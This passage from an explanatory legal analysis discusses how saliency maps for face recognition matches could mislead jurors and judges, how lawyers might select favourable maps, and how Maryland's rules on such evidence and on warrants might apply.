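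A saliency map could add to that danger. Jurors are untrained and are comparing strangers' faces, and a map can mark the nose and mouth as similar whether the match is true or false. Jurors may mistake red patches on both faces for the result of a scientific test. This is an inference from other tasks, in which explanations sometimes made people accept more wrong answers, not from experiments with jurors.

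Lawyers could also mislead a court by choosing which map to show. A prosecutor could show the similarity map and leave out the dissimilarity map, or try several methods and present the map that marks the most convincing features. The defence could do the reverse. A court that admitted a map would need to know how the expert made it, how the method performs on known false matches and what other methods showed.

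Maryland keeps face recognition results out of trials. If a court counted a saliency map as one of those results, the ban might stop even a defendant from using the map to show that a match was flawed, because the wording is not limited to prosecutors.

The danger may be greater when police apply for a warrant, because the suspect is not there to object. Maryland lets judges consider a match at that stage if other evidence supports it. A judge who saw only the suspect's map would learn where the two faces were alike, but not that other people had scored higher. In the search that ranked Miles eighth, the seven pictures above his would have had red areas too, so a judge who saw all eight maps would have less reason to be impressed by his.
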